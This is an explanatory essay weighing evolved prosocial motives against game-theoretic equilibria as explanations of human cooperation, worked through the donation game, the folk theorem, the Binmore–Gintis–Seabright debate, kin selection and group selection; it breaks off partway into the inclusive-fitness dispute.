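# Do evolved prosocial motives or game-theoretic equilibria better explain human cooperation?

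## The question and the two explanations

Humans help one another on a scale unusual among animals, and much of that help goes to people who are neither relatives nor friends. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about why. A stock example is the tip a traveller leaves at a restaurant in a foreign town she never plans to see again. No law obliges her to leave it. As Krasnow and Delton (2016) observe in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, the waiter is not related to her, he will have no chance to repay her, and nobody she knows is watching. *Why humans might help strangers* gives the examples of people giving up seats on crowded buses and helping parents carry prams down stairs.

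Most people seem to find it unsurprising that travellers tip. In a telephone survey of Canadian city-dwellers, reported in the *American Economic Review* in 1986, Kahneman et al. asked one group how much most people tip on a ten-dollar meal at a restaurant they visit often, and another group how much most people tip in a city they don't expect to visit again. The average answers were $1.28 and $1.27. These answers are beliefs about what other diners leave, so they are better evidence of what people think human motives are than of the motives themselves.

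One explanation of the tip is that the traveller cares about the waiter, or about treating him fairly. Another is that tipping benefits her at home, where diners return and companions notice, and she has kept the habit abroad. Both explanations fit, so to find where they differ we need a case simple enough that we can write down the incentives.

### A single round of giving

The donation game is such a case, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents its repeated form as the most basic model of reciprocity. Two players, Ann and Bob, decide at the same time whether to give or keep. Giving lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, while keeping changes neither payoff. Let b = 3 and c = 1, in whatever units the players value. Each cell below lists Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

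| | Bob gives | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ann cares only about her own payoff. If Bob gives, she gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Bob keeps, she gets −1 by giving and 0 by keeping. Either way, giving leaves her 1 worse off, because the 3 it creates all goes to Bob. Bob reasons the same way, so both keep and get 0, although each would have had 2 if both had given. Mutual keeping is a Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual giving is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 instead of 2 by keeping. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

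Ann may give because she cares about Bob's payoff or because keeping would reduce her own payoff later. If she values each unit that reaches Bob at w units of her own, she will give up 1 unit to send him 3 whenever w is greater than one third, even in a single round with a stranger. If she cares only about her own payoff, she can still have reason to give when she and Bob will play again and he will stop giving if she stops. Keeping then gains her 1 unit today but loses her 2 in every later round. The folk theorem generalizes this second case. In a repeated game, where the same players keep meeting and can react to what happened before, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome as an equilibrium.

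### Concern for others, or a pattern that pays

The first school holds that people like Ann really have a w well above zero, or something close to it. A prosocial motive is a desire for another person's welfare, or for fairness, that a person does not hold for the sake of some return. The economist Herbert Gintis, one of the school's leading advocates, argues in *Evolution of Cooperation* (2012) that people cooperate partly out of self-interest but also because they care how others fare, want to uphold social norms and value ethical conduct for its own sake.

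Much of the experimental work on this side concerns strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate, and to punish those who do not, at a personal cost that one does not expect to recover. The definition quoted in *Morals Matter in Economic Games* (Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, 2013) rules out both present and future material rewards. In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) claim that strong reciprocity can produce almost universal cooperation where purely self-interested behaviour would make cooperation collapse. They also claim that the leading evolutionary theories cannot explain strong reciprocity. These theories include kin selection (selection for helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes), direct reciprocity (repayment by the person one helped) and indirect reciprocity (repayment by others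 who know of the help).

Strong reciprocity is much narrower than benevolence. Gintis describes strong reciprocators as people who behave altruistically as long as others do too, and who punish those who act unfairly by the prevailing norms. A strong reciprocator could therefore still be harsh with anyone she judged to have cheated.

The second school goes back to Thomas Hobbes. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) sees the modern debate as continuing one that Joseph Butler began in the 1720s, when he tried to rebut Hobbes's account of cooperation as largely rational self-interest. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and people must settle on the same one to cooperate. Binmore, a game theorist, argues that social norms, such as norms of fairness, select that equilibrium. A norm lasts because nobody gains by breaking it alone. In a small community, neighbours can easily see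 each other's conduct, their sanctions can start mild and grow harsher, and an insider who stays friendly with an outcast risks his own standing.

Binmore expects people to reach an equilibrium by trial and error, with little calculation, if the problem is simple, the stakes matter to them and they have time to learn. He thinks beginners in a laboratory apply whatever norm the situation calls to mind, even if that norm suits the repeated games of daily life and not the game they are playing.

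He also accepts that prosocial motives exist. He thinks that most people will make small sacrifices for strangers, that some will occasionally make big ones, and that only a tiny fraction of people, the saints, will make big ones regularly. In the donation game, for example, a person with w = 0.1 will give up 1 to bring a stranger more than 10, but not to bring him 3. So the dispute is largely about how strong these motives are, and how much everyday cooperation they could sustain on their own.

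Everyday observations seldom show which explanation is right. Binmore cites a survey in which the share of Americans who thought it acceptable to cheat on their taxes had risen from 11 to 17 per cent in five years. He also cites a tax commissioner's comment that people who comply while others cheat start to feel like chumps. Binmore takes this as support for the assumption that people learn to exploit a rule once they have seen others do so. But the commissioner himself attributed it to a sense of fairness, which would also make a strong reciprocator resent paying.

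### Motives and reproductive success

Some of the confusion in this literature comes from the word altruism. Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the actor wants. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder may be altruistic in this sense without wishing anyone well. A father who loves his daughter for her own sake has a prosocial motive, yet he raises his own reproductive success by feeding her. So evidence that our ancestors benefited from helping others is not evidence that their real motive was to benefit themselves.

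McCullough and Pedersen explain in *The Evolution of Generosity* why helping puzzles biologists. A gene that led its bearers to benefit others at the expense of their own reproduction should lose out to a mutant gene that stopped the giving. Yet many organisms have mechanisms for delivering benefits to others, including, in humans, the ones that move us to care about other people. Biologists therefore have to explain how natural selection could have produced these mechanisms.

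A proximate explanation names the psychological cause of a behaviour, and an ultimate explanation gives the evolutionary reason why that cause exists. Krasnow and Delton illustrate the difference with food. The ultimate explanation of many food preferences is that our ancestors benefited from seeking out calories, which were scarce. The proximate explanation of eating a second dessert is that it tastes good, as it does even when food is plentiful.

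Critics have accused advocates of strong reciprocity of presenting a psychological mechanism as an evolutionary explanation. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, rejects the charge. In his reading, the advocates agree that strong reciprocity itself needs an evolutionary explanation, and they seek it in the joint evolution of genes and culture. On this account, if a group already has norms and refuses to share food or mate with people who break them, people who can internalize those norms will tend to leave more descendants.

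### Why the explanations are not simple rivals

That account includes something very like an equilibrium. Shunning left people who broke the norm worse off, and sincere attachment to the norm evolved among people who benefited from keeping it.

Krasnow and Delton arrive at a similar combination without appealing to competition between groups. A person who meets a stranger can err by helping someone she will never see again, or by refusing to help someone who would have become a lifelong partner. The first mistake does her a little harm, but the second may do a great deal. Selection should then favour people who tend to help even when the meeting looks like a one-off, and they need not think about the future to do so. If this is right, the traveller tips because she wants to, and she wants to because reciprocity benefited her ancestors. Binmore doubts that people are as inflexible as strong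 reciprocity would imply, but he allows that strong reciprocity would be more plausible if it had developed from self-interested reciprocity.

A motive can also sustain an equilibrium. Punishing someone leaves the punisher worse off, so a purely self-interested player will not punish a person she will never meet again, and her threats to do so are not credible. Binmore describes a model by Jakub Steiner in which slight anger at free riders, people who enjoy a common benefit without contributing to it, is enough to sustain full cooperation among otherwise selfish players. In the model's equilibrium, players punish only the worst free rider. They share the burden of punishing, so each loses very little. Anyone who free rides alone is automatically the worst, so nobody free rides.

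The two sides overlap a great deal, and Don Ross, Binmore's ally in the same exchange, tried to reconcile them by pointing out that any consistent behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. A generous player is then one whose function includes other people's payoffs. Binmore replied that such descriptions are empty unless a function that fits behaviour in one situation also predicts behaviour in a new one. That seems right, and the same standard should apply to his own side, since a determined theorist could imagine a repeated game behind almost any act of kindness.

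### Taking the incentives away

The key predictions are about what people do when the self-interested reasons for cooperating disappear. If Ann expects to deal with Bob again, she has a reason to protect the 2 per round that she can earn with him. If other people are watching, she has a reason to be generous because they may later be generous to her. Punishment deters her if it costs her more than the 1 she saves by keeping. All three reasons require dependence, meaning that Ann must need, or fear to lose, something that Bob or the onlookers control.

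If Ann is purely self-interested and understands her position, she stops giving once the last of these incentives has gone. If she is following a habit she learnt where giving benefited her, she gives at first, then less and less as she discovers that she gains nothing from it. If her w is above one third, she keeps giving, though a strong reciprocator would stop on finding that others were taking advantage of her. A single kind act towards a stranger is therefore evidence that Ann isn't acting from calculated self-interest, but we can't tell from it whether she is acting from habit or concern for the stranger.

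A further complication is that an evolved motive may itself respond to signs that the other person is useful. Krasnow and Delton cite evidence that people are readier to punish bad behaviour in someone with whom they intend to cooperate later. Concern for others might work the same way. It could be sincere and still weaken as the other person seemed less likely to be a future partner.

Experimenters use three games to try to remove the incentives. In a public goods game, each player may pay into a common pot that benefits everyone but returns the payer less than she paid. With four players and a pot that the experimenter doubles, each player gets fifty cents for every dollar paid in. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In a dictator game, one player divides the money and the other must accept.

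Comparing ultimatum and dictator games isolates the effect of punishment, because only the ultimatum game lets the recipient punish a low offer by refusing it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) used this logic in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, a companion paper to their tipping survey. Students in an ultimatum game offered on average between $4.21 and $4.76 out of $10, depending on the class, but fear of refusal could explain such offers. The researchers therefore asked 161 Cornell students to divide $20 with an anonymous classmate who could not refuse, and 122 of them (76 per cent) chose an even split. However, the only alternative was to keep $18 and give $2, so students who would have preferred to keep $12 could not do so, and only eight pairs, drawn at random, received any money.

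Dependence on other people is much harder to remove. A student who plays a dictator game for ten minutes still needs other people's help and good opinion afterwards, and her habits come from living among them. The owner of an AI so capable and obedient that he no longer needed other people's labour or consent would lose nearly every self-interested reason to treat them well, perhaps permanently. If cooperation rests mainly on equilibrium, little would be left to sustain his good conduct. If it rests on prosocial motives, his conduct would depend on how strong those motives are in him and whether they last once he no longer needs anyone else.

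## Repeated-game theory: how self-interested people can sustain cooperation

Suppose Ann and Bob care only about their own payoffs but expect to keep meeting. A gift still costs the giver c = 1 and brings the other player b = 3. Bob gives in every round until Ann keeps, and after that he always keeps. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Whether Ann should give depends on how much she values the later rounds.

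The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to the next round compared with this one. If δ is 0.5, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1 to her now, and the same payoff two rounds from now is worth 0.5. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the next round won't happen, for instance because Bob might move away.

If Ann gives in every round, she gets b − c each time, and the whole stream is worth

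(b − c) + δ(b − c) + δ²(b − c) + … = (b − c)/(1 − δ).

If she keeps, she gets b once and nothing afterwards, because Bob has stopped giving and she has no reason to give to him. Giving is therefore at least as good as keeping when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to

δ ≥ c/b.

In our example the threshold for δ is 1/3. With δ = 0.5, steady giving is worth 4 to Ann and keeping is worth 3. With δ = 0.2, steady giving is worth only 2.5, so she keeps. If Ann also plays grim trigger, Bob faces the same choice. Mutual giving is then an equilibrium above the threshold, even if neither cares about the other.

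The threat behind this equilibrium is credible because once both players have started keeping, neither gains by giving alone. But the argument fails if both know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both keep. Their choices in the round before then can't change the last one, so they keep in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

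### The folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this argument to other games and to more players. It got its name because game theorists shared it before anyone published it. The theorem uses the idea of a minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone who knows what they are doing and responds as well as she can. In the donation game, the worst Bob can do to Ann is to keep. Her best response is to keep as well, so her minmax payoff is 0. No equilibrium can give her less than 0 on average, because she can guarantee herself at least 0 by never giving.

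If the players are patient enough, the theorem guarantees that any pattern of play that gives every player more, on average, than his or her minmax payoff has an equilibrium of the repeated game that produces the same payoffs. The proof uses a strategy much like grim trigger. Everyone follows the pattern, and if one player departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax payoff from then on. She gains once by departing and loses in every later round, so the losses outweigh the gain if her discount factor is close enough to 1.

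The theorem needs some strong assumptions, and Seabright (2006) lists the main ones in *The evolution of fairness norms*, a critical essay on Binmore's work. People must interact repeatedly and must not discount the future too heavily. They must also be able to see whether others are keeping to the pattern, and to retaliate in a way that hurts the offender without harming themselves too much. No outside authority has to enforce anything, so the theorem appeals to followers of Hobbes who want to explain how people cooperated before there were states.

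### Too many equilibria

The theorem shows what patient people could sustain but doesn't predict what they will do. Never giving is also an equilibrium of the repeated donation game, however patient the players are. If Bob never gives, each gift lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and brings her nothing back, so she doesn't give either.

Many of the cooperative equilibria are also unequal. Suppose Bob gives in every round and Ann gives only in every second round. Ann then averages 2.5 per round and Bob averages 0.5. Bob would prefer equal terms, but if Ann will stop giving altogether when he insists on them, he is better off accepting the unequal ones. Grim trigger sustains this arrangement as long as both discount factors are at least about 0.77. So people can cooperate in the game theorist's sense while one of them gets nearly all the benefit.

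One way to narrow down the possible strategies is to ask which would spread in a population where people copy whoever is doing well. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. In our donation game, it sustains cooperation at the same level of patience as grim trigger. If Ann keeps once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to giving, she gains 1 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so cheating doesn't benefit her when δ is at least 1/3.

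Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If Bob once keeps by accident, Ann keeps in the next round. Bob gives in that round but retaliates in the one after, and the two take turns punishing each other until another mistake breaks the pattern. Over a long game with occasional errors, each averages only 1 per round instead of 2. Theorists have therefore studied more forgiving strategies. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes gives even after the other player has kept. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, so two players using it return to mutual giving two rounds after a slip.

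Forgiveness can also undermine cooperation. In a population of reciprocators, people who give unconditionally do just as well because everyone is giving, so their numbers can drift upwards. Once there are enough of them, people who never give can exploit them and spread. Binmore accuses Axelrod of stopping his simulations before the nasty strategies that evolution produces in the long run had time to appear. Many later simulations found cycles in which cooperation broke down and took a long time to return.

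Reciprocity does better in newer simulations. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated players whose strategies depended on what happened in the last round or two. Players usually copied others who had earned more, and occasionally switched to a strategy at random. In populations of 100 with few random switches, donation games often got stuck at low payoffs. In populations of 1,000 or more with more frequent random switches, players gave nearly all the time, even when the cost of a gift was 99.7 per cent of its benefit. Nowak's explanation is that cooperation usually ends when reciprocators drift into being too lenient, and a large population that keeps trying new strategies contains a mixture that slows this drift.

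These results are encouraging for the equilibrium explanation, but they depend on favorable assumptions. In most of the simulations, the players didn't discount the future and moved by mistake only once in ten thousand rounds. New strategies also mostly gave either almost always or almost never in a particular situation, and Nowak found that cooperation fell a great deal without this bias.

A simple strategy can cope with mistakes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, study a player who remembers only a running count. The count rises by one whenever both players do the same thing, even if both keep, and the player gives only once the count has reached a set threshold. If the other player then keeps, the count returns to zero. In an endlessly repeated game without discounting, this strategy is an equilibrium when the threshold is at least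 c/(b − c), because a cheat gains c once, then loses b − c in each round spent rebuilding the count. In our example, one round of rebuilding is enough. If a gift cost the giver 1 and brought the recipient only 1.1, the pair would need ten rounds.

### Fairness as a way of choosing

Evolution might thus favour equilibria in which people help each other, but a community still has to settle who gives how much. Binmore offers an answer in *Natural Justice* (2005). As he explains in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), animals that share food insure themselves against hunger. A band of hunters could share food in many ways, and if the hunters are patient, a great number of these will be equilibria. They all gain if they can agree on one without a fight. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) proposes that fairness norms evolved among our prehuman ancestors to select one of the infinitely many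 efficient equilibria of this "game of life". An equilibrium is efficient if nobody could have more without somebody else having less.

This differs from choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone is equally happy with either side. Seabright compares it to a couple deciding whose name to register the car in, when that will affect who gets to drive it. Both want the car registered, but each may care whose name is used.

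Binmore borrows the original position from the philosopher John Rawls to say which equilibrium counts as fair. We imagine people bargaining over the rules of their society without knowing which member of it they will turn out to be. In Binmore's version, evolution and culture have given us norms that pick roughly the bargain such people would strike. The bargain also has to be an equilibrium once everyone knows who they are, so the people who do worst from it must still prefer it to walking away. Seabright explains that this requirement makes the result more egalitarian than maximizing total welfare would. He adds that it may explain why many societies between the age of hunter-gatherers and our own were so unequal, since many of them depended on slaves, who couldn't walk away.

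In this theory a fairness norm specifies what people should do, but they comply because they fear how others will react. Seabright quotes an example from *Natural Justice*, in which children look after their elderly parents because the community would censure them if they didn't. Binmore accepts that people care about their kin, so he presumably allows that affection also plays a part. But the example shows how closely people would have to watch one another if fear of censure were the main motive.

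### Large groups

Two people can punish each other by withholding help, but in a large group this punishment is much less targeted. In a public goods game, for example, each player can pay a dollar into a pot, which is then doubled. If one player doesn't pay and the rest respond by stopping, they punish each other along with the offender.

Mistakes, rather than impatience, make cooperation hard to sustain in large groups. If everyone stops paying for good as soon as anyone fails to pay, full contribution is an equilibrium with four players when δ is at least 1/3, and with a thousand players when δ is at least about 1/2. But if each person accidentally fails to pay one time in a hundred, everyone will pay in 96 per cent of rounds in a group of four, 37 per cent in a group of a hundred, and almost none in a group of a thousand. In the larger groups, this rule would therefore end cooperation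 almost at once. A group of a hundred could instead tolerate, say, twenty failures per round, but then any one person could usually stop paying without consequences.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma played in randomly formed groups, where a reciprocator cooperates only if enough of the others did so last time. They found that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups get larger. While reciprocators are rare, those who demand that nearly everyone else cooperate hardly ever land in a group that meets their threshold, and those who demand less end up supporting free riders.

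This objection still applies to Nowak's large populations, because his players always meet in pairs and can each respond to a particular partner. Paying taxes and conserving a fishery are problems for the whole group at once.

The natural reply is that real communities punish only the offender, by gossiping about her and no longer inviting her, while still contributing to the common pot. Gintis objected that watching and punishing both burden the people who do them. Binmore answers that watching is little burden in a small community, and that the neighbours in his own village enjoyed keeping track of him and his eccentric visitors. People who fail to punish risk being punished themselves, which game theorists call second-order punishment. By Binmore's account, Gintis denies that people really do this, a denial Binmore considers out of touch with reality.

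I think most readers who have lived in a village or worked in a small office will side with Binmore here, but his reply covers only communities of that size. Larger societies hire police officers, judges and tax inspectors, who could also be selfish. David Hume advised people to design institutions that would be proof against knaves. Seabright points out that this could mean either that an institution would work even if everyone were a knave, or only that it would survive a few. He thinks our courts and police are of the second kind. A corrupt policeman has to worry about facing a judge who isn't corrupt. If every judge decided every case for private advantage, the system would collapse, unless we accepted far more intrusive surveillance than we have now.

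### Cheating that nobody sees

The basic folk theorem assumes that everyone sees what everyone else has done. Seabright doubts that this was ever true, even in small hunter-gatherer bands. Hunters split up to cut off their prey, and someone who found a store of honey could eat some and hide the rest. Where cheating is that easy, people will also suspect and punish companions who did nothing wrong. Seabright accepts Gintis's argument that even slightly unreliable retaliation can make cooperation break down dramatically.

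Private information makes cooperation even harder to sustain. Suppose Ann sees Bob hide the honey but Carol doesn't. If Ann then refuses to share with Bob, Carol may punish her for mistreating a man who seems to have done nothing wrong. Ann therefore has a reason to keep sharing with Bob, which gives him less reason to be honest. Game theorists have proved versions of the folk theorem for players with noisy and even private information, but these show only that suitable strategies exist for very patient players, not that real people would find them.

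Seabright poses a dilemma for Binmore. If hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to deter selfish people from cheating, they also met often enough to bargain over how to share. A sense of fairness would then have been useless, and probably a handicap against harder bargainers. If they didn't watch each other that closely, a sense of fairness might have helped them coordinate, but determined cheats would have undermined many of the arrangements that seemed fair.

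Binmore replies that bargaining would indeed work, and that it often replaces fairness in modern commerce. But he thinks our capacity for fairness evolved before language, when nobody could negotiate in anything like the modern sense. This answers the first half of the dilemma well, since creatures without language could have watched each other closely and still needed some other way to agree. It doesn't answer the second half, because Binmore still needs our ancestors to have caught enough of the cheating. His evidence for this comes mostly from the habits of small communities, where Seabright's lone honey-gatherer could still have cheated unseen.

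### Whether the equilibria would last

Gintis raises a more technical objection in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006). He argues that it is a mistake to base a theory of justice on the folk theorem, because its equilibria lack dynamic stability in games with several players. An equilibrium is dynamically stable if learning or natural selection brings the population back to it after a few people change their behaviour, by accident or experiment. Without this stability, an equilibrium is unlikely to last, like a pencil balanced on its point.

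Binmore answers that this test is too strict, because no single fixed strategy in an indefinitely repeated game can pass it. He and the economist Larry Samuelson argue that a population will drift for long periods through sets of equilibria that all give the same payoffs. People's strategies may change while their behaviour stays much the same.

Nowak's simulations support part of this. In them, cooperative populations drift among strategies and, under the right conditions, cooperate nearly all the time. But small populations can also drift out of cooperation altogether. These results are for pairs, so they can't settle Gintis's objection, which is about games with several players. Binmore's answer doesn't address the number of players either, so the objection stands on this point.

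### A few people who really do reciprocate

Seabright's own solution is to add a modest amount of strong reciprocity. He agrees with Binmore that most people's departures from self-interest are small. But small departures can have large effects, because selfish people may cooperate to benefit from reciprocators or to pass for reciprocators themselves. Seabright suspects that Binmore dismisses reciprocity because he can't see "how so little yeast can raise so much dough".

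Yet Binmore's reply to his critics contains a model in which this happens. The model matches eight employers and nine workers randomly and anonymously in each of a fixed number of periods. Each employer publicly offers a high or a low wage, and a worker on the high wage can work hard or shirk. At the low wage, employer and worker each get 0.1. At the high wage, each gets 0.9 if the worker works hard, but if she shirks, she gets 1 and the employer gets 0. If everyone is selfish, employers never offer the high wage. Workers would shirk in the last period, so employers would offer the low wage then, which leaves workers no reason to work hard in the period before, and so on back to the first.

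Now suppose each player has a one-in-eight chance of being a reciprocator, who pays well and works hard until he sees anyone do otherwise, and then never does so again. On average, only about two of the seventeen players will be reciprocators. There is then an equilibrium in which selfish employers always offer high wages and selfish workers work hard until the final period, when they shirk. They don't shirk earlier because that might provoke a reciprocator into publicly offering a low wage, and the other employers would follow. Even in the final period, a selfish employer does best to offer the high wage. The worker has a one-in-eight chance of being a reciprocator, which would earn the employer 0.9, so the offer is worth 0.1125 on average, slightly more than the 0.1 he could be sure of otherwise.

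The two men still disagree about why the reciprocators reciprocate. Binmore thinks they need not have any inborn taste for reciprocity and may have absorbed everyday norms more deeply than other people. Seabright thinks evolution gave people a real preference for it. He points out that employers ask whether an applicant is honest, whereas if incentives explained everything, they would only need to know how well they could monitor the applicant. He also imagines a trader making first contact with an isolated band. Purely selfish people would rob him, because they would have no reason to expect him back. These examples make it plausible that character matters, but honesty could still be a habit that people learn because it benefits them.

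We can use the donation game to see how self-interest and concern for others combine. Let each player value a unit that reaches the other at w units of their own, as before. With grim trigger, b = 3 and c = 1, giving is an equilibrium when

δ ≥ (1 − 3w)/(3 − w).

The threshold is 1/3 when w is 0, as before, but falls to about 0.24 when w is 0.1 and about 0.14 when w is 0.2. At w = 1/3 it reaches 0, and the players give even if they will never meet again. Concern too weak to make anyone give to a stranger therefore lets less patient people cooperate.

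The folk theorem proves that people can cooperate without prosocial motives, which many had assumed was impossible. It doesn't show that people who cooperate lack such motives. If Ann and Bob meet every week and δ is 0.9, they can sustain mutual giving whether w is 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and an observer who saw only their gifts couldn't tell which value was correct. But if Bob's gifts became worth less to Ann than the 1 she gives up, no discount factor below 1 would be high enough to sustain her giving, and only concern for him could keep her giving.

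## Models of kin selection and group selection

Concern for others can sustain giving that no amount of patience would, but acting on it lowers a person's own chances of surviving and reproducing, and natural selection tends to remove traits that do this. Biologists have two main explanations for why concern for others persists. Kin selection favours helping relatives. In group selection, genes for helping spread because groups whose members help one another survive or grow more than other groups.

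### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping relatives will spread. His rule, as Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, states it, is

rb > c.

Here c is the reproduction the helper gives up and b is the reproduction the recipient gains. Their relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that they share a given gene through common descent.

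Let b = 3 and c = 1 as before, but now count surviving children. If Ann has one child fewer so that her brother can have three more, the gene loses one unit of reproduction through her and gains 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 units through him, so it spreads. If she does the same for a first cousin, whose relatedness to her is 1/8, the gain is only 3 × 1/8 = 0.375, and the gene dies out. It would spread only if the cousin had more than eight extra children for each one Ann gave up. For an unrelated stranger, r is zero, so no benefit is large enough.

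Hamilton's rule has the same form as the condition for Ann to give in a single round, which is that w, the value she puts on a unit that reaches Bob, exceeds c/b. If selection had shaped her feelings to fit the rule exactly, w would be about 1/2 for her brother, 1/8 for her cousin and 0 for a stranger, but her concern for her brother would still be a real prosocial motive.

Because b and c are effects on reproduction, a gift of food can satisfy Hamilton's rule even between distant relatives. A hunter with more meat than her family can eat loses almost nothing by feeding a hungry cousin.

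### How closely related were our ancestors' neighbours?

Kin selection might still explain kindness to strangers if our ancestors rarely met any. In a band of close relatives, people who were kind to whoever lived nearby would mostly have been kind to their kin. Their descendants might keep this disposition in a city, where their neighbours are no longer relatives.

Evidence from present-day foragers gives this idea little support. In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) collected genealogies from Agta foragers in the northern Philippines. Across 15 camps, an adult's average relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074, well below that of first cousins. For kin selection to favour helping a random campmate, the campmate would have to gain more than 13 times what the helper lost. Average relatedness within groups was 0.080 across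 34 forager populations, against 0.34 for meerkats and 0.46 for Damaraland mole-rats, which live in extended families. Modern foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones. Ethnographers have probably recorded too few of the more hierarchical forager societies, but Dyble and colleagues expect that relatedness was even lower in those, because their groups were larger.

In-laws strengthen the case for kin selection somewhat. A man shares no recent ancestry with his sister's husband, but his nephews and nieces do better if the husband does well. Counting such ties, Dyble and colleagues estimate that an Agta adult would be about 15 per cent as closely related to a random adult campmate's future child as to their own. If the help turned into extra children, the campmate would have to gain between six and seven for each one the helper gave up for kin selection to favour helping.

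These averages also hide a lot of variation. Only about a quarter of the pairs of adults in an Agta camp are genetic relatives, and the Agta share smaller items of food mainly within clusters of closely related households, as kin selection would predict. Childcare is shared more widely. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports that unrelated campmates and siblings are the two groups most involved with children among both the Agta and the BaYaka, another foraging people. Among the Agta, reciprocity is the best predictor of who looks after unrelated children. So kin selection can explain devotion to a few people and perhaps some warmth towards a camp, but it doesn't explain cooperation with strangers such as the foreign waiter.

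### Selection between groups

Darwin suggested that tribes of brave and loyal people would defeat other tribes, so that these virtues would spread. The difficulty is that within a tribe, the brave are more likely to die than the people they protect. An equation devised by George Price separates these two effects. Bowles (2006), in *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*, uses a version that we can write as

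Δp = V_between × β_group + V_within × β_individual.

Here Δp is the change in altruists' share of the whole population from one generation to the next. V_between is the variance between groups in their share of altruists, and V_within is the average variance within groups. β_group, which is positive, is the effect of a higher share of altruists on a group's average reproduction. β_individual, which is negative, is the effect of being an altruist on a person's own reproduction within the group. Altruism spreads only if the positive term is larger in magnitude than the negative one.

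In a simple example, two groups each have 100 people, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. Without altruism, everyone would have 10 children, all of the same type as the parent, but each altruist has one fewer so that a random member of her group can have three more. Altruists average 11.4 children in the first group and 9.6 in the second, while the others average 12.4 and 10.6. The altruists' share therefore falls in both groups, from 80 to 78.6 per cent in the first and from 20 to 18.5 per cent in the second. But their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 50.2 per cent, because the first group has 1,160 children and the second only 1,040.

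In the equation, the group term is 0.09 × 2 = 0.18 and the individual term is 0.16 × −1 = −0.16, which leaves a gain of 0.02. (Bowles assumes that the total population stays the same size. Here it grows, so we divide by the average number of children, 11, to get the actual rise of about 0.002.)

Geneticists describe how much groups differ by F_ST, the share of all the variation that lies between groups. In the example it is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.36. In large groups with this simple pattern of costs and benefits, altruism spreads when

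F_ST × b > c.

Altruists passed only narrowly in the example (0.36 × 3 = 1.08, just above the threshold of 1), even though one group had four times as many altruists as the other. Real groups are usually much more alike. The geneticist Sewall Wright guessed that F_ST among human groups might be about 0.02. Bowles collected 13 estimates for recent foragers, with a median of 0.076 and a range from 0.007 among !Kung bands in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian populations. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, note that critics consider Bowles's figure inflated. They cite a study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo in which the largest value was 0.002.

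| Groups compared | F_ST | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| The two groups in the example | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Native Siberian populations | 0.170 | 5.9 |
| Median for recent foragers | 0.076 | 13 |
| Wright's guess | 0.02 | 50 |
| !Kung bands | 0.007 | 143 |
| Congolese ethnic groups (largest value) | 0.002 | 500 |

Few everyday favours benefit others 13 times as much as they set back the giver, let alone 500 times. Group selection could have made people generous in general only if groups differed more than most of these figures indicate, or if something raised the benefits of altruism or reduced the sacrifice it required.

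### One theory or two?

The condition F_ST × b > c has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with F_ST in place of r, because F_ST measures how much larger the share of altruists is among an altruist's groupmates than among a non-altruist's. In the example, 68 per cent of an average altruist's groupmates are altruists, compared with 32 per cent for an average non-altruist. The difference, 0.36, is F_ST. It brings altruists an extra 0.36 × 3 = 1.08 children each, slightly more than the one they give up. We can therefore explain the result by saying either that altruistic groups grew faster or that altruists tended to receive help from other altruists, since both calculations give the same answer.

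Many biologists conclude that kin selection and group selection are the same theory in two notations. But in 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson criticized Hamilton's approach in *Nature*. They objected to inclusive fitness, Hamilton's measure of an individual's success, which adds the individual's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. Wilson had once been one of the measure's main proponents. Woodford (2019) recounts in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that 137 biologists signed one of the replies.

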